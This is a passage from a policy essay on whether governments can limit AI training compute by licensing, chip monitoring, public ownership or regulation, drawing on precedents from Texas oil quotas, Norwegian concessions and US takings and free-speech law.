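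It would also ban training that companies already do. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time, had used about three times that amount. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit to allow for better algorithms. A government could instead set the limit above the computing power used to train any existing model and license only the next generation. That would take less from companies but give up much of the safety margin that the low limit was meant to provide.

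### What the hardware can do today

Governments can enforce licences for AI training only as well as inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, from those governments could use now to those that exist only as ideas. He finds that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least developed.

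The most useful records are those that cloud companies already keep for billing. They show how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. They don't cover companies that run their own hardware, or show what a customer is doing at another provider. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use. In tests it was 95 percent accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers trying to disguise their work. Power use alone is a cruder guide, because a climate simulation can look much like a training run.

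Inspectors could also impose a fairly simple physical restriction by making owners connect their chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables would effectively prevent large-scale training while letting owners keep serving customers.

Building the limit into the chip is still a research problem. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the company designed the counters to find faults, and owners could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. One proposal would scatter about 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each of which would block work once an allowance ran out. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another proposal would put a supervising processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. Ansari cites an assessment that found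 no working prototypes, and an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, and by then the supply chain may be less concentrated.

Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which every chip carries a digital licence that expires, and the chip slows down or stops if the regulator doesn't renew it. The most dangerous training runs might need digital signatures from several parties, much as locks on nuclear weapons can require more than one authorised person. They call these ideas highly speculative and warn that a remote off switch would attract hackers.

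In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would station human inspectors at the data centres, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors couldn't verify. The United States already uses on-site inspectors in other industries. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are there.

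### A lever that few states hold

Every country with state-owned oil can decide for itself whether to license a new field, but very few have comparable control over chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of countries could determine who receives compute. Brazil could forbid large training runs within its borders, but it couldn't stop Nvidia from selling the same chips to someone in Texas.

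One reply is that underground fuels are unevenly distributed too. A country with no oil cannot limit supply by refusing drilling licences, and it depends on producers much as most governments in the CNAS index depend on American chip companies. This is a fair point, but oil importers can choose among many more suppliers.

Concentration also makes a joint limit easier to arrange. If a few oil producers stop drilling, the others can sell more, so a fossil fuel treaty needs many members before it has much effect on world supply. An agreement on chips could have a large effect if only the United States, China, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could get nearly all other states to join by offering access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions.

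This is a good answer for someone who wants a worldwide limit and doesn't much mind who enforces it, but it is less reassuring to the governments that would be subject to the limit. The earlier draft would have given every member one vote in the main assembly and set up a 15-member council with ten elected seats. The later one starts with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues defend this by saying that it reflects where power lies and that a smaller council can change the rules faster.

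Even the United States can't control the whole chain because, as CNAS notes, it relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad. It could still pass a law requiring licences for training in domestic data centres, but it would need help from the Netherlands and Taiwan to control the world's supply of new chips.

Taiwan's position is especially awkward because China claims it as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear arms control. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, under which Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would follow an agreement it had never signed.

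## The case for public ownership of AI inputs, and the case against it

A government can buy what it doesn't own, as Britain did with coal. Under the Coal Act of 1938, Parliament paid private owners £66.45 million for the coal in the ground, and mining companies then leased it from a public commission. Some Americans now want the public to own part of the AI industry, mostly through shares in its companies.

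Advocates of public ownership usually argue that the public helped create AI's value. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit everyone. Kim Sung-jae, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, points to publicly funded research, electricity infrastructure and tax incentives. His model is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company that grew out of a federal dam and factories Henry Ford had tried to acquire in 1921.

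These are mainly arguments about who should get the money. To limit supply, a government needs the power to withhold chips and models, and owning shares in a company doesn't automatically give it that power. The company owns them, and its managers decide what to do with them.

### Minority stakes and golden shares

In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*, the government paid with federal funding it had already promised Intel but not yet disbursed, and received 433.3 million shares at a little over $20 each.

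The government became Intel's largest single shareholder, but it has almost no say in how the company is run. Intel described the stake in its filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The deal does put some pressure on the company, because the government may buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

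The stake has done very well as an investment. It was worth roughly $41 billion in late October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however small the stake. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm. The veto covers decisions such as closing plants or moving production abroad. That September, the share helped to keep a plant in Illinois processing steel. US Steel had planned to stop processing there but dropped the plan after the government objected.

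Kim reports proposals for golden shares in AI companies that would let governments veto decisions threatening public safety. If the veto covered large training runs, it would be much closer to a supply lever than the Intel stake is. But it would bind only companies that had issued such a share, whereas a law requiring a licence would apply to every developer, including new ones.

The Trump administration already owns stakes in 41 private businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported by CBS News. Mint counts 43 deals, including rights to buy shares later, and puts total spending at around $30 billion. The deals involve chipmakers and companies in minerals and quantum computing, but no leading AI developer.

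### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

OpenAI itself proposed a form of public ownership in an April 2026 policy paper. Its "Public Wealth Fund" would invest in frontier developers and in companies using AI, and could distribute the returns to American households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a June CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing public ownership with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate the shares.

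Reports in early July put the donation at 5 percent of OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and said political pressure on the company was rising. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies give similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $62 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), up from about $43 billion at the March valuation. But 5 percent of the votes wouldn't let the government block a decision that the other shareholders supported. To block one, it would need special rights, like those attached to the US Steel share.

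President Trump has encouraged the idea of public ownership but hasn't committed to it. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and that he and Sanders weren't so far apart on economics. When TIME later asked him about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters that, as of July, Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

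Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. That is ten times the stake OpenAI reportedly offered. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI-related activities, and The Trusted Professional reports that these include data centres and computing infrastructure. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the public got half of the AI business.

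Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the bill is openly meant to give the public control. Senator Bernie Sanders argues in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and use them to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

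Half the votes would be enough to block anything that needs a majority of shareholders. But shareholders don't normally vote on whether to train a model. Executives and sometimes the board decide that, so board seats could matter more than the size of the stake. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*, written before the bill's text came out, says that the government would have equal representation on each board. If a board had to approve every large training run, the government's directors could stop one by withholding their votes, much as a Norwegian ministry can hold up an oil field.

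Sanders structured the transfer as a tax, and governments don't compensate people for taxes. Companies would probably challenge this in court. They could argue that it is really a taking, or that it is a direct tax on property, which the US Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

The bill's financial promises are also uncertain. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion and that an annual dividend of 5 percent could pay every American more than $1,000. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. Sanders replied that the public couldn't lose money on shares it hadn't paid for. That is fair, but the payments would still require $350 billion a year. The commission could sell shares to raise the money, but each sale would reduce its votes.

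By December 2026 the government had not adopted any of these plans. Roll Call (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are considering how public stakes could serve their goals, with the 2028 election in mind. But the AI bills planned for January concern electricity costs, independent safety testing and legal liability, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*.

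The latest idea is a federal stake in Nvidia. Trump said in November that it was "probably not too late" for one, and White House officials told Semafor on 1 December that people should take the idea seriously, though he had not yet raised it with the company. According to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, the Intel deal would be hard to copy because Nvidia has no comparable federal grants to convert into shares. Trump has said he worries about being accused of insider trading, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that Nvidia doesn't need government help (Townhall, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*, 2026). The government already takes a share of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China, but that arrangement gives it no equity.

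### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Sanders's office cites Alaska and Norway as places where ordinary people benefit from a fund built on national wealth. Alaska's voters created their Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The fund invests at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and related income, and residents receive a yearly dividend. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, about what Sanders promises from AI.

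Alaska receives royalties because it owns the oil. It chose the land around Prudhoe Bay, North America's largest oil field, as part of its federal land grant at statehood. The Statehood Act requires Alaska to keep the minerals when it sells land from that grant. Companies therefore need a state lease to drill there, and they pay the state a share of what they produce.

Alaska controls drilling on its land through its power to grant or refuse leases, which is separate from the Permanent Fund. The state could abolish the fund and still refuse to lease, or stop leasing and keep the fund. An AI fund holding donated shares would pay a similar dividend, but it would not give the state ownership of the underlying resource. OpenAI would still own its models and decide when to train the next one.

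Sanders's fund would come closer to Alaska's position because its shares would carry votes, but it would control only the companies whose shares it held. Alaska owns the oil under state land no matter which company wants to extract it.

### Publicly owned computing power

A government could instead own AI inputs by building data centres. It would then decide who uses the machines and for what. It could refuse to host training runs it considered dangerous, though developers could still run them on private chips.

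Public programmes are small compared with private industry. In the United States, a federal task force recommended in 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data. The resource began as a pilot in 2024. The proposed six-year total is about a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

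The European Union's EuroHPC programme has a budget of around €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, compared with roughly 200,000 at xAI's Colossus in early 2025. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and the US Department of Energy has announced a machine of about that size, Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory. Both plans rely on private partners.

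The public could also own AI without the state owning it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the communities who produce and depend on data, models and compute should manage them together. It builds on Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed successfully for centuries under their own rules. In AI, the BigScience collaboration trained a language model on a public supercomputer and released it under an open licence.

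A community like this can limit what its members do with a shared machine, but it has no authority over a company with private chips. BigScience also gave up most of its control when it published the model. To turn public compute into a supply lever, a government would have to own most of the world's leading chips, as in the "compute reserve" that Sastry and colleagues describe, and existing programmes are nowhere near that scale.

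### Nationalisation and emergency seizure

Under full nationalisation, the state would own the companies and all their assets. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces calls for it to the period after ChatGPT's release, and notes that they returned in 2026 when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release.

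Some supporters compare AI with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government title to all fissionable material in the country, and private companies couldn't own nuclear fuel until 1964. That law is probably the closest American precedent for Norway's ownership of oil. But the government had built the nuclear industry during the war, so it had few private owners to pay. By contrast, buying OpenAI alone at its latest valuation would cost $1.25 trillion.

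Once the government owned the leading developers, it could decide not to train a larger model and not to publish the existing models' weights. But researchers could still resign, and foreign developers could continue their work.

In an emergency, a government can control a company's decisions without buying it. The Dutch economy minister did this in September 2025 at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and other products, not AI processors. The minister feared that its technology and production capacity would leave Europe, so he used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give himself power to block or reverse its decisions. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

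The minister could act within days, but China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the company's chips, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after he issued it. Anyone planning a similar order for an AI company would have to consider how much of the company's supply chain lies in countries that might retaliate.

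The main American law of this kind is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to fill government orders before others. The 2023 executive order on AI based its reporting rules on the act's power to collect information. A president might try to use the allocation power to divert chips from a training run, though it isn't clear that a court would accept this. The original act also allowed the president to requisition property, with compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

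In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did not rely on a statute. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize property in labour disputes and decided against it.

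*Youngstown* limits presidents much more than it limits Congress. A president who seized an AI company on his own authority would probably lose in court, but Congress could pass a law allowing the seizure if the government paid compensation. The government can also stop a company quickly without seizing it. In June 2026, a government order took two of Anthropic's models offline when Washington held no stake in the company.

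### Objections to public ownership

The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, opposes every form of public ownership. Its analyst Adam Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and he thinks both rest on the mistaken idea that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that companies in a market find out which ideas work because they are free to try them and fail. In his view, if the government partly owned the industry, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and the market would stagnate.

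This objection is strongest against a government that wants AI to advance quickly. People who want governments to hold AI back may see slower innovation as the purpose of the policy. But Thierer also worries about officials choosing between companies, and supporters of restraint have reason to share that worry, because a government that slowed down every developer except the one it owned would weaken competition without making AI much safer.

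Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every company, so he objects more to the government acting as an owner than to its having authority over AI.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute also sees a conflict of interest. He told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, and that owning shares gives it "a personal stake in the teams". It may then favour its own companies over their competitors. Democrats in Congress have raised a similar concern, that the stakes could influence permits and other regulatory decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict for years because it had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Congress split it up in 1974.

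A government stake in Nvidia would also create a personal conflict of interest for Trump. CBS News reports that he owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of the company's shares, and that the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently. DeHaven thinks the appearance of a conflict would be bad enough.

Public ownership could also be abused for political ends. DeHaven calls the administration's portfolio "completely improvised" and notes that Congress, which authorised the bank rescues of 2008, never approved it. A president who can negotiate stakes privately can offer favours to companies that agree and threaten those that don't. Trump announced the Intel deal days after calling for the company's chief executive to resign. Sanders's commission would have some protection against this, because Congress would draw up the list of candidates and the Senate would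 have to confirm them. The protection would be weaker if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

Opponents also worry that public ownership would remove an independent check on the state. Thierer says that government control of communications technology has endangered speech and freedom, among other things. A private company can refuse a government customer much more easily than government-appointed managers could. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

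Public ownership could reduce the risk that a few executives misuse powerful AI, but it would increase the risk that officials do. A passive minority stake, like the one in Intel, has little effect on either risk. A golden share limited to safety vetoes might be a reasonable compromise. It would let officials stop a training run but not order the company to build something for them, whereas full nationalisation would let them do both.

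## Whether a government must own a resource to limit its supply

A government can limit production of a resource without owning it. From the early 1930s to 1972, the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, decided how much oil private owners could pump from their own land. The Texas Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that a landowner absolutely owns the oil and gas in place, according to the commission's *History of the Railroad Commission 1866-1939*.

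The commission began regulating railways in 1891. Oil pipelines were added in 1917, when the legislature decided that pipelines, like railways, had to serve every customer. A 1919 conservation law gave the commission the power to prevent waste in oil production.

### The rule of capture

Oil and gas flow underground toward any well that lowers the pressure, and under the rule of capture the well's owner owes the neighbours nothing for what comes from under their land. A landowner who waits for a better price may therefore lose the oil to someone else's well. The obvious protection is to drill, preferably near the boundary and before anyone else does.

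Each owner has good reason to do this, but together they drill more wells than the field needs and produce more oil than buyers want. Fast pumping also uses up the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface, and can let in water that traps much of the oil underground. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* describes how this happened at Hendrick, a West Texas field discovered in 1927. Within a year, flooding had made more than half the wells useless, and oil was selling for 10 cents a barrel.

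Producers had tried to solve the problem themselves at the nearby Yates field. William Farish, the president of Humble Oil, offered to build a pipeline if the other companies accepted limits on production. Gulf and Pure, two large producers, stayed out, and the companies that joined risked prosecution for price-fixing.

In 1928 the commission made limits compulsory at the Hendrick field. It capped output at 150,000 barrels a day, a fifth of what the wells could produce, and divided that total among 40-acre units. Some producers defied the order, but the price recovered within a year. By one estimate, the field lasted 20 to 50 percent longer.

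### East Texas and the courts

In October 1930 a prospector known as Dad Joiner struck oil in East Texas, in the largest field yet found. Thousands of small operators rushed in, and by May 1931 they were producing a million barrels a day, a third of the national total. The price fell from $1.10 a barrel to 10 cents, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Railroad Commission Milestones*.

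Many small operators saw quotas as an attack on private property by the large companies. Carl Estes, a local newspaper editor, called those companies "pirates". Some operators ignored the commission's orders, and others got injunctions to block them. The commission's chairman, C. V. Terrell, complained that a case could take two years, while the operators "run their wells wide open, get neighbors' oil and soon bring in water", as the Texas State Library and Archives Commission quotes him. He had one engineer and no geologists, and some of his inspectors were taking bribes.

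The law the commission was trying to enforce was also weak. In 1929 the legislature had said that "waste" did not include economic waste, such as producing more than people would buy. A federal court struck down the first East Texas order in July 1931, finding that it was really aimed at prices. Two weeks later the legislature forbade the commission to limit production to market demand.

Governor Ross Sterling then declared martial law and had every well in the field closed. They reopened after 19 days with a limit of 225 barrels a day each. Time's *East Texas Prorated* put the number of wells at about 1,800, which would make the total around 400,000 barrels a day. Because every well had the same allowance, owners had a reason to drill more. By February 1932 the commission had cut the limit to 75 barrels a well, but the field's total was still about 325,000, which implies more than 4,000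 wells.

The courts continued to rule against Texas. Federal judges held in February 1932 that the governor couldn't take over the commission's job, and in October they blocked the 75-barrel order because Texas law still prohibited limits based on market demand. But the US Supreme Court had upheld such limits in Oklahoma in May 1932, in *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission*. It accepted them as a way of preventing physical waste and treated any effect on prices as incidental.

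The US Constitution therefore allowed states to limit oil production to market demand, which the Texas legislature had forbidden. On 12 November 1932, the legislature hurriedly passed the Market Demand Act in a special session, letting the commission estimate how much oil buyers wanted and divide that amount among producers. A federal court upheld an East Texas quota under the new system in January 1934, nearly three years after the commission's first order for the field.

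Even with the new power, according to *The Laws of Texas, 1931-1933*, the commission could not restrict exploratory drilling in unproven territory, and it could limit output from a new field producing less than 10,000 barrels a day only to prevent waste. It therefore could not keep drillers out of new areas, as Denmark did when it stopped offering them.

### How much one well could produce

A. D. Bond, who worked for Mobil, describes the later version of the calculation in *Working with Oil and Gas Rules and Regulations*. At a monthly hearing, the main buyers told the commission how much Texas crude they wanted. The commissioners then announced a market demand factor, a percentage that applied across the state. They had to start from statewide demand because oil from one field competes with oil from the others, as the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1941) explained.

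Each well also had a maximum daily allowance, which the commission set in a table known as the yardstick. It depended on the well's depth and the area of land assigned to it. A well between 9,500 and 10,000 feet deep on 40 acres had a maximum of 172 barrels a day under the 1965 yardstick. With a market demand factor of 50 percent, it could produce:

172 barrels × 0.50 = 86 barrels a day, or 2,580 barrels in a 30-day month.

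If buyers wanted more and the factor rose to 75 percent, the same well could produce 129 barrels a day, or 3,870 in the month. Before 1963, the commission got similar results by limiting the number of days producers could operate.

The yardstick also corrected the earlier incentive to drill too many wells. At that depth, it allowed one well on 160 acres to produce at most 471 barrels a day, and four wells on 40 acres each to produce a combined 688. An owner who drilled one well instead of four gave up less than a third of the permitted daily output and saved the cost of three wells.

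Some wells were exempt. The first wells in a new field could produce a fixed amount for up to two years, which encouraged exploration. The commission also couldn't cut output from small "marginal" wells, which at this depth meant pumped wells producing up to 35 barrels a day. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *Section C* (2021) still includes this rule and treats cutting a marginal well's output as a form of waste.

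Producers who exceeded their quotas could still try to sell the extra "hot oil" outside Texas. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt banned interstate shipments of it under the National Industrial Recovery Act. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 8–1 in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935; summarised by the Federalist Society). It held that Congress had given the president lawmaking power without enough guidance on how to use it.

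Congress repaired the law within weeks. The Connally Act of February 1935 banned interstate shipment of "contraband oil." The definition, reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Prohibiting Shipment of Petroleum in Violation of State Law* (1939), covered oil produced above a state's limits and anything refined from it. The president could require certificates for shipments. Jasinski's *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935* (2010) lists penalties of a fine of up to $2,000, six months in prison and seizure of the oil. Texas's own law, passed that May, let the state confiscate hot oil and sell it.

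### Why producers accepted quotas, and why the quotas ended

The quotas made oil more expensive, which benefited producers. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Power Years* says that prices were considerably higher than they would have been in a free market. Large companies wanted the stability. Ernest Thompson, who came to dominate the Texas Railroad Commission, won over small producers by granting many exceptions to the rules on well spacing and output. These exceptions led to thousands of barely productive wells, which consumers paid for. Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Panama Refining Co. et al. v. Ryan et al*, likewise say that states regulated oil in significant part to support its price, though the official reason was conservation.

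Texas is therefore good evidence that a state can limit private production, but weaker evidence that it can do so when producers have nothing to gain. A ceiling on AI training might have some of the same appeal for the leading developers, who could keep selling their existing models with less fear that a competitor would overtake them. But an idle chip loses value, whereas an oil producer can sell the same barrel later.

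The quotas had a large effect because Texas produced so much oil. The commission controlled 35 to 45 percent of American oil and gas output between 1930 and the 1970s, according to *Origins of the Texas Railroad Commission's Power to Control Production of Petroleum* (2011). It had much less influence over foreign oil. RootsWeb's *Oil & Natural Gas Industry* records that Texas halved its allowable production when domestic demand fell in 1957 and 1958, but imports kept rising. By 1960 the commission was letting wells operate only eight days a month.

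American demand eventually caught up with what the wells could produce. In March 1972 the commission raised the market demand factor to 100 percent, as the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979* records, though it kept the East Texas field under a tighter limit for a time. Bond wrote that many wells had once been able to exceed their allowances, but the situation had since reversed. The quotas therefore did not limit output from wells that couldn't reach them.

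Texas never gave up the legal power to limit oil production. In 1976 the Texas Railroad Commission cut its market demand factor to 99 percent, mainly to draw Washington's attention to energy policy. It considered bringing quotas back during the oil price collapse of 2020. *Texas E&P professionals favor prorationing by wide margin* (World Oil, 2020) reports that 60.3 percent of the magazine's Texas readers who answered a survey supported the idea. The commission decided against restoring quotas.

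### Norwegian waterfalls and New York gas

Decades before it found oil, Norway used licensing to gain some of the advantages of owning a resource. Its waterfalls were private property, and by 1906 foreign investors had bought more than three-quarters of those developed for power. Under a 1909 law, foreigners and companies needed a government concession to acquire a waterfall. The concession lasted 60 to 90 years, after which the waterfall, dams and power station passed to the state without compensation.

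Opponents argued that this violated section 105 of the Norwegian constitution, which requires full compensation when the state forces someone to give up property. In the Waterfall Case of 1918, the Supreme Court upheld the law four to three. The majority reasoned that the developers had voluntarily accepted the transfer as a condition of the concession, so the state wasn't forcing them to give up property. In the 1960s, Norwegian officials drew on the same concession model for North Sea oil.

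A law on the same principle could license AI companies to do very large training runs if they accept certain conditions. In the United States, though, the conditions would have to be more modest. The Supreme Court has held that when a government demands property in exchange for a land-use permit, the demand must be connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it. A state that made a company surrender its data centre after 60 years would have trouble meeting that test.

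New York stopped high-volume fracking without taking ownership of the gas. The method releases gas by forcing large amounts of water, sand and chemicals into rock. State law already required a permit for each well, so officials could hold up the method from 2008 while they studied its effects. They formally banned it in 2015, citing risks to health and the environment, and the legislature wrote the ban into law in 2020. The ban covers wells that use at least 300,000 gallons of water. Landowners still own their gas and can extract it in other ways, but no other method is profitable for much of it.

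The New York ban is a harder test of regulation than the Texas quotas because landowners got no higher price in return. It shows that a state can refuse permission to extract privately owned fuel and make the refusal last. The ban did much less to limit the total gas supply because companies could drill the same rock formation in Pennsylvania.

### When a restriction becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This clearly applies if the government seizes a field to build a road. Two cases about coal in Pennsylvania show how hard it is to say when the government must also pay an owner who keeps the property but can't use it as planned.

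In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), a company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine the coal below, and the buyer had accepted the risk of damage. A 1921 state law then prohibited mining that would cause homes to sink. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, eight to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation counts as a taking if it "goes too far", and that making coal commercially impractical to mine had nearly the same effect as destroying it.

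Holmes distinguished this from an older law that made neighbouring mines leave a wall of coal between them. Each owner lost some coal but was protected if the mine next door flooded. The Texas quotas had a similar benefit, because an owner who had to pump less also lost less oil to the neighbours.

*Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987) concerned a newer Pennsylvania law against subsidence. The state generally required companies to leave half of the coal beneath buildings and cemeteries to support them. This time the Supreme Court ruled for the state, five to four. The companies had to leave 27 million tons in the ground, less than 2 percent of the coal in their 13 mines, and they hadn't shown that any mine had become unprofitable. The majority also thought the newer law served a broader public interest in safety and the environment.

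Much of the disagreement was over what to compare the loss with. The choice matters because almost any restriction looks total if a court considers only the thing it restricts. Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that the state had taken all of those 27 million tons, while the majority counted them as a small part of a larger property.

When deciding whether a regulation requires compensation, courts now usually weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. They are much stricter about physical seizure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate farmers for the raisins it required them to set aside for the government. The Court recognised that a limit on production might cost a farmer just as much, but said that the Constitution treats the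 two differently. A quota on oil or computing power is therefore more likely to be upheld without compensation than an order to hand some over.

### A ceiling on training compute

Suppose Congress banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each performing about 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the limit in about 116 days. Its owner would then have to end that run, but could still train a different model, serve customers or rent out the chips.

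This looks more like *Keystone* than *Mahon*. If the owner had planned to train one model for a year, and other work paid 10 percent less, the ceiling would cut the cluster's income that year by about 7 percent. A developer's lawyers would probably describe the property more narrowly, as the ability to train a frontier model, and argue that the law had destroyed all of it. The *Keystone* majority rejected a similar argument about coal.

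The real loss could be larger, because a ceiling on every developer would free chips for other work, and rental prices might fall. Companies have also paid for fast networks that are useful mainly for training. A developer that rents chips could lose much more than the chips' owner, because its business depends on producing better models. But the Constitution doesn't guarantee anyone a profitable business, and the Supreme Court remarked in a 1992 case about beachfront land that owners of goods used in commerce should expect new rules, even ones that make the goods worthless. Chips are goods, so their owners would have a weaker claim than landowners.

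A ceiling set above the largest training run so far would also upset fewer of the owners' reasonable expectations than the much lower limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Moving privately owned chips into a government-controlled facility would be closer to the raisin case. A foreign investor might also have a treaty claim, as Rockhopper did against Italy.

Officials would also need a way to check what the chips were doing. The Texas commission required detailed reports from producers, and a 1933 state law set penalties for obstructing inspections. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect privacy to be an obstacle to similar checks on AI. They point to Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone, a dispute that ended before a court settled it. They suggest that monitoring software should record only a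 few facts, such as whether a run has passed the compute threshold, and leave out the training data. They see the main constraint as political. The Supreme Court has said that ordinary health and safety inspections generally aren't takings, which would help a government that wanted to inspect data centres.

### Whether code and weights are speech

AI developers could also argue that restrictions violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The argument grew out of disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the US government used export law to restrict the publication of software. The government also used export law against two AI models in 2026. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

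This protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was a form of speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online because the order addressed what the program did when someone ran it.

It is less clear whether model weights are speech. Publishing them gives researchers information they can study and build on, and many models produce language. But nobody writes the individual numbers to express an idea, and a person can't read them as an explanation of anything. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

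A ceiling on training compute is more likely to survive this objection than a ban on publishing weights, because it would apply before a model existed and regardless of what the model might output. A court would probably ask whether the government had an important reason unrelated to expression, and whether the law restricted more speech than necessary. If the ceiling affected only a handful of companies, developers could compare it to a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 partly because only a few papers had to pay it. A licensing system that let officials reject a model because of the political views in its output would be much more likely to be struck down.

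### What title adds

Owning the resource would protect a government from most of these claims. The First Amendment doesn't require the state to lend its computers to anyone who wants to train a model, and refusing to lend them takes nothing from the applicant. Ownership matters most to a government that wants to stop production completely. The Court in *Keystone* accepted a requirement to leave 2 percent of a company's coal in the ground, but that decision gives little support to a government that wants to leave all of it there. Ownership adds much less when a limit still lets private owners use most of their property.

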